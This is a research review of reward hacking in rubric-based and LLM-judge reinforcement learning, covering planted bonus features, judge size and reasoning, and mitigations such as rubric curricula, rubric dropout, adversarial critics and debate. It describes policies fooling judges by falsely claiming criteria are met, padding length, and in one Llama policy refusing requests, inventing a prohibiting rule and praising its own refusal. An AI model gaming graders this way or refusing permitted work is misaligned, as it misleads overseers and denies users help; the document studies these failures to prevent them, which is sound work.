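Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a policy can train for several hundred steps without trouble on a flawed reward. They created the flaws by adding a fixed bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had some superficial feature, and they recorded the score without the bonus separately. They trained Qwen3-4B with four such features on two datasets, for eight combinations.

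The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. Once this started, the feature usually spread quickly over the next hundred steps. The training reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

The policy first exploited features that already tended to occur in good answers. This makes sense because rewarding good answers also makes their incidental features more common, until the policy has enough examples to learn that a feature raises the reward by itself. It has fewer chances to learn this about a rare feature. More training steps and rollouts provide more chances, so extra compute makes the policy more likely to learn to exploit a flaw the judge already has.

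Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while the three policies that had exploited a bonus scored between 36.1 and 44.4. The bonuses were large and consistent, and a judge's natural biases may be weaker or take a policy longer to find.

### When every rollout gets full marks

A fixed reward can also stop providing a training signal, because when all eight rollouts in a group get full marks, every advantage is zero. The system still uses compute to write and judge those eight answers. If each rollout has a 50% chance of full marks, all eight get them only 0.4% of the time, but this rises to 43% if each has a 90% chance.

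When a checker gives every answer in a group full marks, the policy has usually mastered the problem. Khatri and colleagues left these groups out of each update and permanently dropped problems that the policy solved at least 90% of the time, and both changes raised the performance ceiling. Full marks from a judge can also mean that the rubric doesn't distinguish a good answer from an excellent one, or that the policy has learned to fool the judge.

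In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found the last of these on a large scale. They first trained a small model to imitate answers that a stronger model had written with the rubric in view, then continued with reinforcement learning on science questions. After 600 steps, all eight rollouts received full marks in 41.2% of groups. Many of the answers contained statements that the requirements were met but lacked the required content. When the same judge regraded the suspicious answers with instructions to ignore such statements and quote the passage that met each criterion, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

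Changing how the small model was trained before reinforcement learning largely avoided the problem. Instead of copying the stronger model's finished answers, the small model wrote its own and learned to match the stronger model's probabilities for each next token. After the same reinforcement learning, it scored 0.894, and regrading lowered that only to 0.889. The researchers suspect that the copied answers contained claims of compliance, which reinforcement learning then amplified. But when they no longer told the stronger model to maximize its score, copying still led to hollow answers of another kind, and regrading cut that run's score from 0.677 to 0.362.

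Overly strict scoring can also make rewards too uniform. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all the criteria for a prompt into a single pass-or-fail test, every rollout received the same reward in about two thirds of the rollout groups. Combining criteria makes it harder to earn points for small merits, but it leaves fewer differences in reward for the policy to learn from.

As scores approach the maximum, the groups whose scores still differ become less reliable, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. If seven rollouts get full marks and one gets slightly less, that one has an advantage of −2.65, even if the judge merely misread it. The policy can't learn anything more from such a prompt without a harder criterion.

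## Using a larger judge or letting the judge think longer

Over a long training run, a policy learns to exploit its judge's mistakes, so an obvious remedy is a more accurate judge. Using a larger model, letting it reason longer, or averaging several verdicts usually makes a judge more accurate on a fixed set of answers collected beforehand. But training keeps shifting the policy's answers toward whatever scores higher, so a judge that is accurate on the fixed set may still train a poor policy.

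### What extra judging adds on a fixed test

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* measured how much three kinds of extra judging help. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, scored pairs of attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work on a computer's command line. The researchers knew which attempts had succeeded, so they could count how often the judge gave the successful one the higher score:

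| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Using the probabilities of 20 possible scores instead of one | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Averaging 16 judgements instead of giving one | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| Combining three criteria instead of using one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The finer scores are expected scores, which require hardly any extra compute. Sixteen judgements take about sixteen times the compute of one and add 2.7 points.

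A majority vote over 16 passes of the judge is right 77.4% of the time, a small return on the extra compute. If the judge's mistakes were independent across passes, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The gap implies that the judge mostly repeats the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

The paper also reports training policies with such a judge, but only in robotics and mathematics, where success can be checked. In mathematics, training needed about 10% fewer samples to reach the same result.

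In 2025, DeepSeek presented a judge that writes its own principles, critiques answers against them and combines several verdicts. According to Liu and colleagues, this and other reasoning judges did better than ordinary ones on fixed benchmarks, but the studies didn't systematically test whether training with these judges produced better policies.

### More accurate judges, worse stories

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* measured the effects of judge size and reasoning on judging creative writing. The researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. On new pairs, the judge agreed with the votes 79% of the time. The researchers then used it to label more pairs and trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its choices. At each size, one judge answered immediately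 and another reasoned first.

Each small judge then trained a policy. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge chose one, and the update made the chosen story more likely relative to the other.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the judge that answered immediately trained a policy with a higher peak rating from the reference judge. The average difference was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons, though in three of the eight settings the difference was within the margin of error. Even among reasoning judges, higher accuracy did not always lead to a better policy. A version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

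With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that answered immediately, increasing the judge from 4 billion to 8 billion and then 14 billion parameters raised the peak rating from 1488 to 1549 and then 1719. The gains continued even after the judge was larger than the policy. But doubling the size of the policy and keeping the 4-billion judge did just as well, with a peak of 1736. Increasing the judge's size helped less reliably with reasoning judges, and training with the 14-billion one produced a slightly worse policy than training with the 8-billion one.

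With a reasoning judge, larger policies also started to get worse sooner. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. This may be because a more capable policy finds the judge's weaknesses faster, though the study didn't test this.

These results don't show that reasoning itself was harmful. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train the judges that answered immediately and reinforcement learning to train those that reasoned. The ratings also came from a single reference judge, and a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave a less clear result. It compared the best stories from two of the settings and chose the story from the policy trained without reasoning in 42 of 80 pairs, which is close to chance.

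Highly rated writing could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained without reasoning had the same opening line. A judge that compares two stories for a single prompt can't detect this repetition across prompts, but someone who reads several of the stories would notice it.

### Without reasoning, a larger judge only delays the problem

Liu and colleagues got the opposite result with a reference judge that does reason, gpt-oss-120b. They trained Qwen3 models as judges on its grades, and the policies started from three small models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

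On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b and 0 is chance, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 41.7 before training and 87.8 after. The trained reasoning judges scored 85.9 at 4 billion parameters and 89.3 at 8 billion. From this test alone, a developer might have concluded that reasoning wasn't worth the extra compute.

In policy training, every judge without reasoning led to severe reward hacking, whether it had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their grades from gpt-oss-120b fell. A larger judge generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak grade, but neither the largest judge nor a KL penalty at any of four strengths prevented it.

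A larger judge therefore gives the developer more useful training steps, but the developer still can't tell from the training reward when to stop.

### High grades for answers that skip the task

Reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. The grades that gpt-oss-120b gave the policies rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose rapidly and stayed high. From these grades alone, Liu and colleagues could have concluded that a judge that thinks longer makes long training safe.

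The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge had learned to refuse the request, invent a rule that prohibited it, and praise its own refusal. It did this consistently in the 100 answers the researchers inspected. gpt-oss-120b gave these answers high grades, even though its instructions told it to give very low scores to text written to win points. Several further changes to the instructions didn't stop this.

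The exploit also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6% with answers that avoided the writing task, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard technical prompts. The policies based on the two Qwen models scored lower than the Llama policy in creative writing.

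Using even more judge compute made the exploit more effective. Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, which took about six times as long. This policy also scored well by writing text designed to mislead the judge. It got 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost the same as o3 on both.

### What the reasoning judge had copied

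The reasoning judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores. In the first stage of training, called distillation, they learned to reproduce the reasoning it wrote before each score. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to gpt-oss-120b's, though this mainly reduced the share of malformed outputs, from 5–10% to below 1%.

Liu and colleagues then changed the judges in several ways:

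| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's grades for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Very high |

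A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on the fixed test doesn't predict whether the policies it trains get high grades. The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less often than the 8-billion judge without distillation, and less often than either 14-billion judge, but of these judges, only its policies got very high grades. A 1.7-billion reasoning judge also failed, although its policies declined less than those trained by a judge of the same size without reasoning.

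The amount of reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8-billion judge on short, medium and long reasoning from gpt-oss-120b:

| Average reasoning per verdict | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|
| 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| 982 tokens | 89.3 |

Each increase in the judge's reasoning length used nearly five times as many tokens. The first increase removed about 30% of the remaining disagreement, and the second removed about 24%. In training, the judge with the shortest reasoning led to the worst reward hacking. Policies trained with the medium-length judge got higher grades, but on average their grades were still lower than those of policies trained with the longest-reasoning judge.

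Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and distillation make a judge more effective, as measured by gpt-oss-120b's grades. The Llama policy's outputs suggest a less encouraging explanation for the results. A judge that imitates gpt-oss-120b imperfectly has weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b doesn't share, so when a policy exploits them, gpt-oss-120b's grades fall and reveal the problem. A judge that has copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning has fewer of these weaknesses, and the policy eventually finds one that both models share. Both scores then rise together, and the reference judge can no longer detect the reward hacking.

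This might also explain why *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found the opposite. In each study, the highest-rated policies were trained with judges that worked like the reference judge. Liu and colleagues' reference judge reasoned, and the reasoning judges that had copied it did best. The creative-writing reference judge answered immediately, as did the most successful small judges in that study. The creative-writing researchers mention a similar possibility, that judges without reasoning benefited from preferences they shared with the reference judge. If so, neither ranking is strong evidence of which kind of judge would train policies that readers prefer.

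Some of the slow improvement before step 700 may have been real. Liu and colleagues didn't have people rate the policies at that stage, and the answers they show in detail are late ones from a single policy.

### When a cheap judge was good enough

In contrast, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that cheap judges can train policies nearly as well as expensive ones. Several of the researchers work for Handshake AI, which sells training data and could benefit if training on rubrics became cheaper.

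One study tested 52 models as rubric judges and chose 12 of them to train policies. It trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions from HealthBench, but only the 8-billion-parameter model on finance and law questions from PRBench. The judge gave a separate verdict on each criterion in the rubric, and the reward was a weighted sum of these verdicts. Reference judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then graded the trained policies with the same rubrics.

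They highlight Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google, as a cheap judge. Averaged over the three subjects, it gave the 8-billion-parameter policy 95% of the improvement that the best judge in each comparison gave, and its grading cost 98.8% less than that of the reference judges. GPT-oss-20B's grading cost 99.7% less than that of the reference judges. It gave 82% of the best judge's improvement on average, but only 46% on the mixed set of easier and harder medical questions.

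At the recorded prices, grading the 96,000 answers in a 100-step training run would cost about $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $43 with Gemma 4 26B. Most of that difference comes from the price per token, because Opus used only about four times as many tokens. The 98.8% figure therefore doesn't measure a reduction in computation.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing how well the policies trained with it did, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse. They also never trained a policy with any of the three reference judges, because of the cost. The 95% is therefore relative to the best judge they tried, and a policy trained with Opus might have been much better. They did try strong judges such as Grok 4.20, and the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with it scored highest on the mixed medical questions, at 0.46 compared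 with 0.45 for the one trained with Gemma.

### Weak judges and a collapse

On the harder medical questions, the choice of judge made a large difference. Agreement here is an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a judge credits criteria that the reference judges reject and when it misses criteria that they credit:

| Training judge | Agreement | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
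|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Training with LFM2 24B, the least accurate judge, still improved the largest policy but made the two smaller ones worse than their starting models. The smallest policy's answers shrank from about 800 tokens to about one within 50 steps.

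Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges as often as Gemma 4 26B did, yet every policy it trained ended up worse than its starting model. The 8-billion-parameter policy was judged by the same model it started from, but the 4- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies also did badly, so self-judging can't be the whole explanation. Plesner and colleagues couldn't identify the cause.

They also estimated how much of the variation in policy scores a simple measure of agreement could account for. When they left out the judge Qwen3 8B, a judge's accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation associated with the choice of judge. When they included it, no measure they tried accounted for more than about 10% for the 8-billion-parameter policy. A fixed test can therefore help rule out a very poor judge, but it can miss one that ruins the policy.

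The claim that a cheap judge is good enough is also weaker for small policies. On the mixed medical questions, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.38 before training and 0.41 after training with the best judge. With GPT-oss-20B as the judge, its score fell to 0.36, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.29 to 0.26. Plesner and colleagues didn't run controlled repeats, so differences this small may be noise.

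### Why the two studies disagree

Liu and colleagues found that even their best judges led to reward hacking, while Plesner and colleagues found that several cheap ones worked well. Training length may explain much of this difference. The medical runs lasted about 100 steps and the PRBench runs about 50, compared with up to 1,200 for Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues' policies also wrote at least twelve times as many answers, which gave them more chances to find an exploit. Their grades from gpt-oss-120b started to rise rapidly only after several hundred steps. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, the policy trained by the weaker judge also improved on HealthBench until step 200, then got worse.

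Step counts aren't directly comparable, because Plesner and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher, so each step could change the policy more. Training can also fail within 100 steps, as it did for the policies trained by LFM2 24B and Qwen3 8B. Running the Gemma judges for 1,000 steps and reading the answers would be a direct test.

Rubrics may also have helped. An answer that refuses a medical question and praises itself might persuade a judge to give it a high overall score, but it seems less likely to pass a dozen separate questions about whether it names the right drug or recommends urgent care. Liu and colleagues gave rubrics to their 14-billion-parameter judge and reward hacking still occurred, but that judge used the whole rubric to give one overall score, so their experiment doesn't test separate verdicts. Separate verdicts can also be exploited, since policies in *OPD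 Before RL* got full marks by claiming to meet criteria that they hadn't met.

More worryingly, the three reference judges may share weaknesses with the training judges. Any two reference judges agreed on 84% to 91% of criteria, and all three agreed on 81.5%. Two human experts checked 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no errors, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The agreement figures come from a fixed set of answers, so they don't show whether the judges would agree, or be right, about the trained policies' answers.

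Using judges from three companies gives only limited protection. The exploit Liu and colleagues found arose in training with a judge based on an Alibaba model, but it also fooled two OpenAI models, one of them in a different kind of test. Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 could share a similar weakness, in which case an exploit could raise all three grades.

Plesner and colleagues reported that answers became much longer, though they didn't test specifically for reward hacking. On PRBench, the average answer grew from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just below the limit of 5,000. By the end, between 35% and 96% of answers were cut off, depending on the run. This happened with every judge. Longer answers can meet more criteria, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges without a rubric could prefer the starting model to a policy that had learned to write longer answers.

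If all the judges reward length in the same way, they will train similar policies, and a judge that uses little compute will look as good as one that uses a lot. That would fit the finance results, where six of eight judges trained policies that scored 0.45 or 0.46, compared with 0.23 before training. GPT-oss-120B was one of the exceptions. It was among the most accurate judges, but its policy scored only 0.38. By the end of that run, 96% of answers were cut off at the length limit, which may have lowered the score.

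### The judge's strength and its lead over the policy

Whitehouse and colleagues argued that a judge must be more capable than the policy it trains. Every improvement in the policy would require a better judge if the capability gap between them matters most, but a good judge could remain useful as policies improve if its own capability matters more.

To compare these explanations, Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. The judges saw only the problem and the solution, but Wang had the answer key and could count how many wrong solutions they accepted. The measure of reward hacking was

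$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

where F is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts late in training and F₀ is the share it accepted at the start. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong solutions at first and 60% later, h is 0.5, so the policy has learned to get half of the possible additional mistakes past the judge.

Wang measured each judge's strength before training by how reliably it scored correct solutions above wrong ones. Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, stronger judges had lower values of h, with a rank correlation of −0.69 and a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between h and the judge's lead over the policy was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero.

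A comparison Wang planned in advance also counts against the judge's lead over the policy as the explanation. A 3-billion-parameter judge with the smaller policy had a larger lead, in both parameters and measured skill, than a 7-billion-parameter judge with the larger policy. Yet the policy trained by the 3-billion-parameter judge reached an h of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. Twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Almost all the judges were at least as large as their policies, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a policy becomes much stronger than its judge.

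Within a model family, larger judges were harder to fool. With the smaller policy, h fell from 0.98 for a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.82 at 3 billion and 0.37 at 7 billion. Size predicted h much less reliably across families. A Llama judge with 8 billion parameters had an h of 0.67, and an OLMo judge with 7 billion had an h of 0.85.

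## Rewards that are changed during training

A more accurate judge often delays reward hacking without preventing it. Developers can instead keep the same judge and change what it rewards during training. A policy usually needs many updates to learn an exploit, so changing the reward soon enough may prevent it from learning one. Developers can add criteria, hide some at random, rewrite them, or train a critic to find faults in the policy's current answers.

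Motwani and colleagues measured how quickly a fixed criterion stops being useful. They trained several models for 200 steps, each on a single criterion such as plot coherence. The models kept improving on their own criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked around step 100 and then declined.

### A new criterion every 100 steps

Their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, therefore adds a criterion every 100 steps:

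1. Freeze a copy of the starting model to act as the judge.
2. Draw a prompt and have the policy write eight stories.
3. For each criterion in use, have the judge compare every pair of stories, and calculate each story's win rate.
4. Combine each story's win rates into one reward and update the policy.
5. After every 100 steps, add the next criterion from the list.

The newest criterion always carries half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. If k criteria are in use (k > 1) and W_i^(m) is story i's win rate on criterion m, the reward is

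$$R_i = \frac{1}{2}\,W_i^{(k)} + \frac{1}{2(k-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{k-1} W_i^{(m)}$$

At step 450, five criteria are in use, and the newest is whether the story shows emotions instead of stating them. Suppose one lighthouse story wins all seven of its comparisons on that criterion but three of seven on each older one. A second story wins three of seven on the new criterion and six of seven on each older one. Their rewards are 0.71 and 0.64, so the update favours the first story. With equal weights, the rewards would be 0.54 and 0.77.

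The list has 13 criteria. The first is whether the story does what the prompt asked. Plot, character and tension follow, and originality is added last, at step 1,200. By then, each earlier criterion has about 4% of the weight.

Motwani and colleagues also explain why they judge one criterion at a time. If a judge gives a single verdict on the whole list, a difference in originality affects that verdict only in proportion to the weight α that originality carries. When the two stories are closely matched, the verdict's statistical information about originality, relative to a verdict on originality alone, is

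$$\frac{I_{whole}}{I_{single}} \approx \alpha^2$$

With 13 equal criteria, the ratio is 1/169. The argument assumes that the judge is equally sensitive in both cases, and it concerns what we can learn from a verdict about one criterion, not about the whole story. Judging each criterion separately also takes far more judge compute. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so with 13 criteria the last phase needs 364 verdicts per prompt, compared with eight if the judge scores each story once.

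### How much the curriculum adds

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories, the policy's win rate against its starting model reached about 75% by step 1,300, averaged over five runs. A policy trained on absolute scores for the whole list levelled off at 55–65% within a few hundred steps. On another benchmark, Creative Writing v3, the trained policy won 69.3% of comparisons with GPT-5.2 as judge, 65.4% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 59.2% with Claude 4.5 Opus. It won 40.0% of its FictionBench comparisons with the untrained Qwen3-8B, up from 12.1% before training.

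Three professional annotators preferred the trained policy's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. They didn't rate stories from a policy trained on a fixed list, so this result supports the method as a whole but not the curriculum in particular.

The ablations, which remove or replace one part of the method, separate the curriculum from the pairwise comparisons. The figures are win rates against the starting model, with GPT-5.2 as the judge:

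| Training | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, absolute scores | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Whole list, absolute scores, some criteria dropped at random | 65.7% | 55.4% |
| Whole list, pairwise | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Curriculum, absolute scores | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Curriculum, pairwise, no extra weight on the newest criterion | 72.1% | 66.1% |
| Full method | 73.9% | 69.3% |

Most of the gain in fiction came from comparing stories in pairs. Adding the curriculum to pairwise judging raised the win rates by only 4.3 and 1.1 percentage points. A FictionBench evaluation covers 40 pairs of stories, each judged seven times, so a difference of four points could easily be noise.

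The curriculum may matter more for diversity. The full method kept 93% of the policy's initial entropy, but without the curriculum entropy fell to 83% of its initial value within 300 steps. With absolute scores for the whole list, it fell to 73%. That policy also repeated phrases more often than the starting model and put stray symbols into some of its stories. The judge can't choose between stories that are all alike, so the curriculum could have a larger effect in a longer run.

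Training with the criteria in three random orders gave 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0% on FictionBench, and Motwani and colleagues conclude from this that the order hardly matters. On Creative Writing v3, the same three orders ranged from 51.4% to 72.1%, so the order may matter, or the measurements may be very noisy.

They also trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench, this time adding one of 13 medical criteria every 50 steps. The table gives the improvement in score over the starting model, on the full benchmark and on a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had validated:

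| Training | Full benchmark | Validated subset |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, absolute scores | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| A separate rubric for each question | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Curriculum, absolute scores | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Full method | 14.6% | 25.4% |

In medicine, the curriculum produced most of the gain and pairwise judging added little. Motwani and colleagues suggest this is because medical criteria are easier to check, so a judge's absolute scores are already informative. That explanation also fits the fiction results, but two subjects are too few to confirm it.

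### Who supplied the criteria

The method doesn't need new labels or a stronger teacher, but someone has to write the list of criteria. Motwani and colleagues specified the fiction criteria by hand, which they name as a limitation. They derived the medical criteria from HealthBench's rubrics, which physicians wrote, and from another published set. The policy therefore trained on criteria taken partly from the test used to evaluate it. This overlap probably made the gains over the starting model larger than they would be on an unrelated medical test, but it doesn't explain why the curriculum beat the other methods.

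Extra training helped here while there were still criteria to add. The runs ended 100 steps after the thirteenth criterion was added, so they don't show what happens when training continues with none left to add. Further improvement might require more human knowledge about fiction, or a model that can come up with useful criteria itself.

The training was also shorter than the step count suggests. Even if the reported batch size of eight means eight prompts with eight stories each, 1,300 steps produce only about 83,000 stories. The policies that learned to fool gpt-oss-120b had generated at least 1.2 million answers. A curriculum might still work after that much training, but this experiment didn't test that.

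### Hiding criteria at random

A developer with no more criteria to add can still vary which of the existing ones are used. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Scale AI, leaves out a random share f of the criteria at each training step. The reward is the usual weighted sum over the remaining criteria, divided by their total weight.

The rewards for all rollouts of a prompt are based on the same reduced list of criteria, so they remain comparable. The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, so the method needs no extra judge compute.

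Dropout doesn't change which answers score higher on average, but it makes some rewards noisier than others. Suppose two answers are each six points ahead of their group's average, one because of a single criterion and the other by one point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of staying, both leads average three points, but the standard deviation is 3.0 for the first answer and 1.2 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion is therefore rewarded less consistently than improvement across many criteria. The researchers offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

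To measure reward hacking, they had the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the policy every 20 steps on questions outside the training set. The reference judge costs at least 20 times as much per token. They tracked the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that the training judge accepted but the reference judge rejected. A constant bias in either judge could create a gap but couldn't make one score fall while the other rises, so they looked for a gap that widened during training.

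Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy trained on medical questions reached its best reference score, 31.2%, around step 240. The reference score then fell while the training judge's score rose to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. With dropout, the reference scores were:

| Criteria hidden | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
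|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the peak scores, but scores fell less afterward. In science, the reference score dropped 16 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 22 points without dropout. The advantage lasted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none.

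Almost all these results come from single training runs. In one medical setting that was repeated, two 4-billion-parameter policies trained with half the criteria hidden averaged 26.2% and 23.1% late in training, while the policy trained with none hidden averaged 23.2%. The medical gains of one to three points could therefore be chance, though the seven-point gain in science is less likely to be.

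Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria ask for the same fact in different words, and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, at least one of them stays in seven cases out of eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and hiding each group as a whole. This raised reference scores late in training by another 0.8 to 2.8 points, though the 2.8-point gain is measured against the worse of the two repeated runs.

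They also tested the opposite idea, giving more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differed most. A policy trained this way did worse than one trained on the unchanged rubric, perhaps because the extra weight fell on the criteria it was learning to exploit. Rubric Curriculum RL also concentrates the reward, but moves the extra weight to another criterion after 100 steps.

Dropout adds no outside information, so it fairly tests whether varying the reward is enough by itself. It made longer training less harmful, but the additional steps still didn't help. At least in medicine, a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout. It is more useful when the developer can't tell where the peak is, which is usual without a checker.

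### A critic with a validator

Random dropout takes no account of what the policy is currently getting wrong. A critic can look for those faults specifically. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train a policy and a critic against each other. The critic reads an answer and proposes one criterion that the answer probably fails. An external validator then checks whether it does. If the validator confirms the fault, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise the policy gets 1 and the critic gets 0. The policy π and critic c pursue opposite aims:

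$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y,c(x,y))\right]$$

where R is 1 if answer y meets the proposed criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Unlike with a weighted sum, one confirmed fault costs the answer its whole reward.

*RLAC* tested this on short biographies, using a validator that checked each disputed fact against Wikipedia. With an 8-billion-parameter policy and eight-sentence biographies, its training method raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checks every fact reached 86.7% but needed 438,949 validator calls, compared with 76,800 for *RLAC*. The difference in calls makes sense because the finished biographies contained about 27 facts each, of which three were wrong. Checking one fact at random would find an error about 11% of the time, while a good critic needs one or two attempts to find one.

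The critic therefore made validation much more efficient, but validation still relied on Wikipedia to establish which facts were true. The same kind of validation also produced the test scores, so a policy that had learned to exploit the validator's errors would have appeared to improve. The method also did well on code, where running a test can show whether a criticism is correct. A critic could flag the lighthouse story's ending as dull, but no validator could confirm that.

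### Debate before a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) replace the validator with a judge model. At Google DeepMind, they trained one policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play two roles. As the generator, it solved a mathematics problem, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. A smaller frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the exchange. It read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes went to the generator, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

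A critic can help a weak judge if checking an objection is easier than finding the mistake. The judge might read a long solution without noticing that a sign changed halfway through, but see the problem once the critic points to the line.

The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, apart from one comparison run with an answer key. Without a critic, the policy's training reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate for much longer, and the policy held its peak accuracy through many more steps:

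| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key, though that is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the stable accuracy more important in practice. Some of that stability may come from slower learning, since debate training used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. But slower learning doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

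Hacking started sooner with an even weaker judge, but letting the generator answer the critic compensated for this. This is some evidence that more debate can make up for a weaker judge.

The critic can also learn to fool the judge, because it is rewarded for being persuasive, not for being right. In early experiments, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. The researchers solved this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50 to 150 words, though such short critiques may leave out useful explanations. They think that without such restrictions, debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default. In concurrent work they cite, Wells and colleagues used a similar design and found that the policy became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

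Of the methods here, debate gives the most direct support to the claim that extra compute alone can improve a policy. The training used no labels, handwritten list of criteria or stronger model, and the policy soon became stronger than the judge. But the evidence is from mathematics, where an objection can point to a definite error. Two critics could argue equally persuasively for and against a story's ending, and neither would necessarily help the judge predict what readers prefer. Without correct answers, an imbalance between the players would also be harder to spot, unless the critic was winning nearly every time.

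### Rubrics that evolve during training

*EvoLM* (2026) trains a policy together with a model that writes the rubrics used to score it. The training favours rubrics that help a small frozen judge tell better answers from worse ones. The rubrics can change as the policy's answers change, so criteria that no longer separate the answers can be dropped. The paper reports that this method, which uses no human annotations, proprietary models or task-specific checkers, produced better rubrics than frontier models did, and better policies than training with those models' rubrics.

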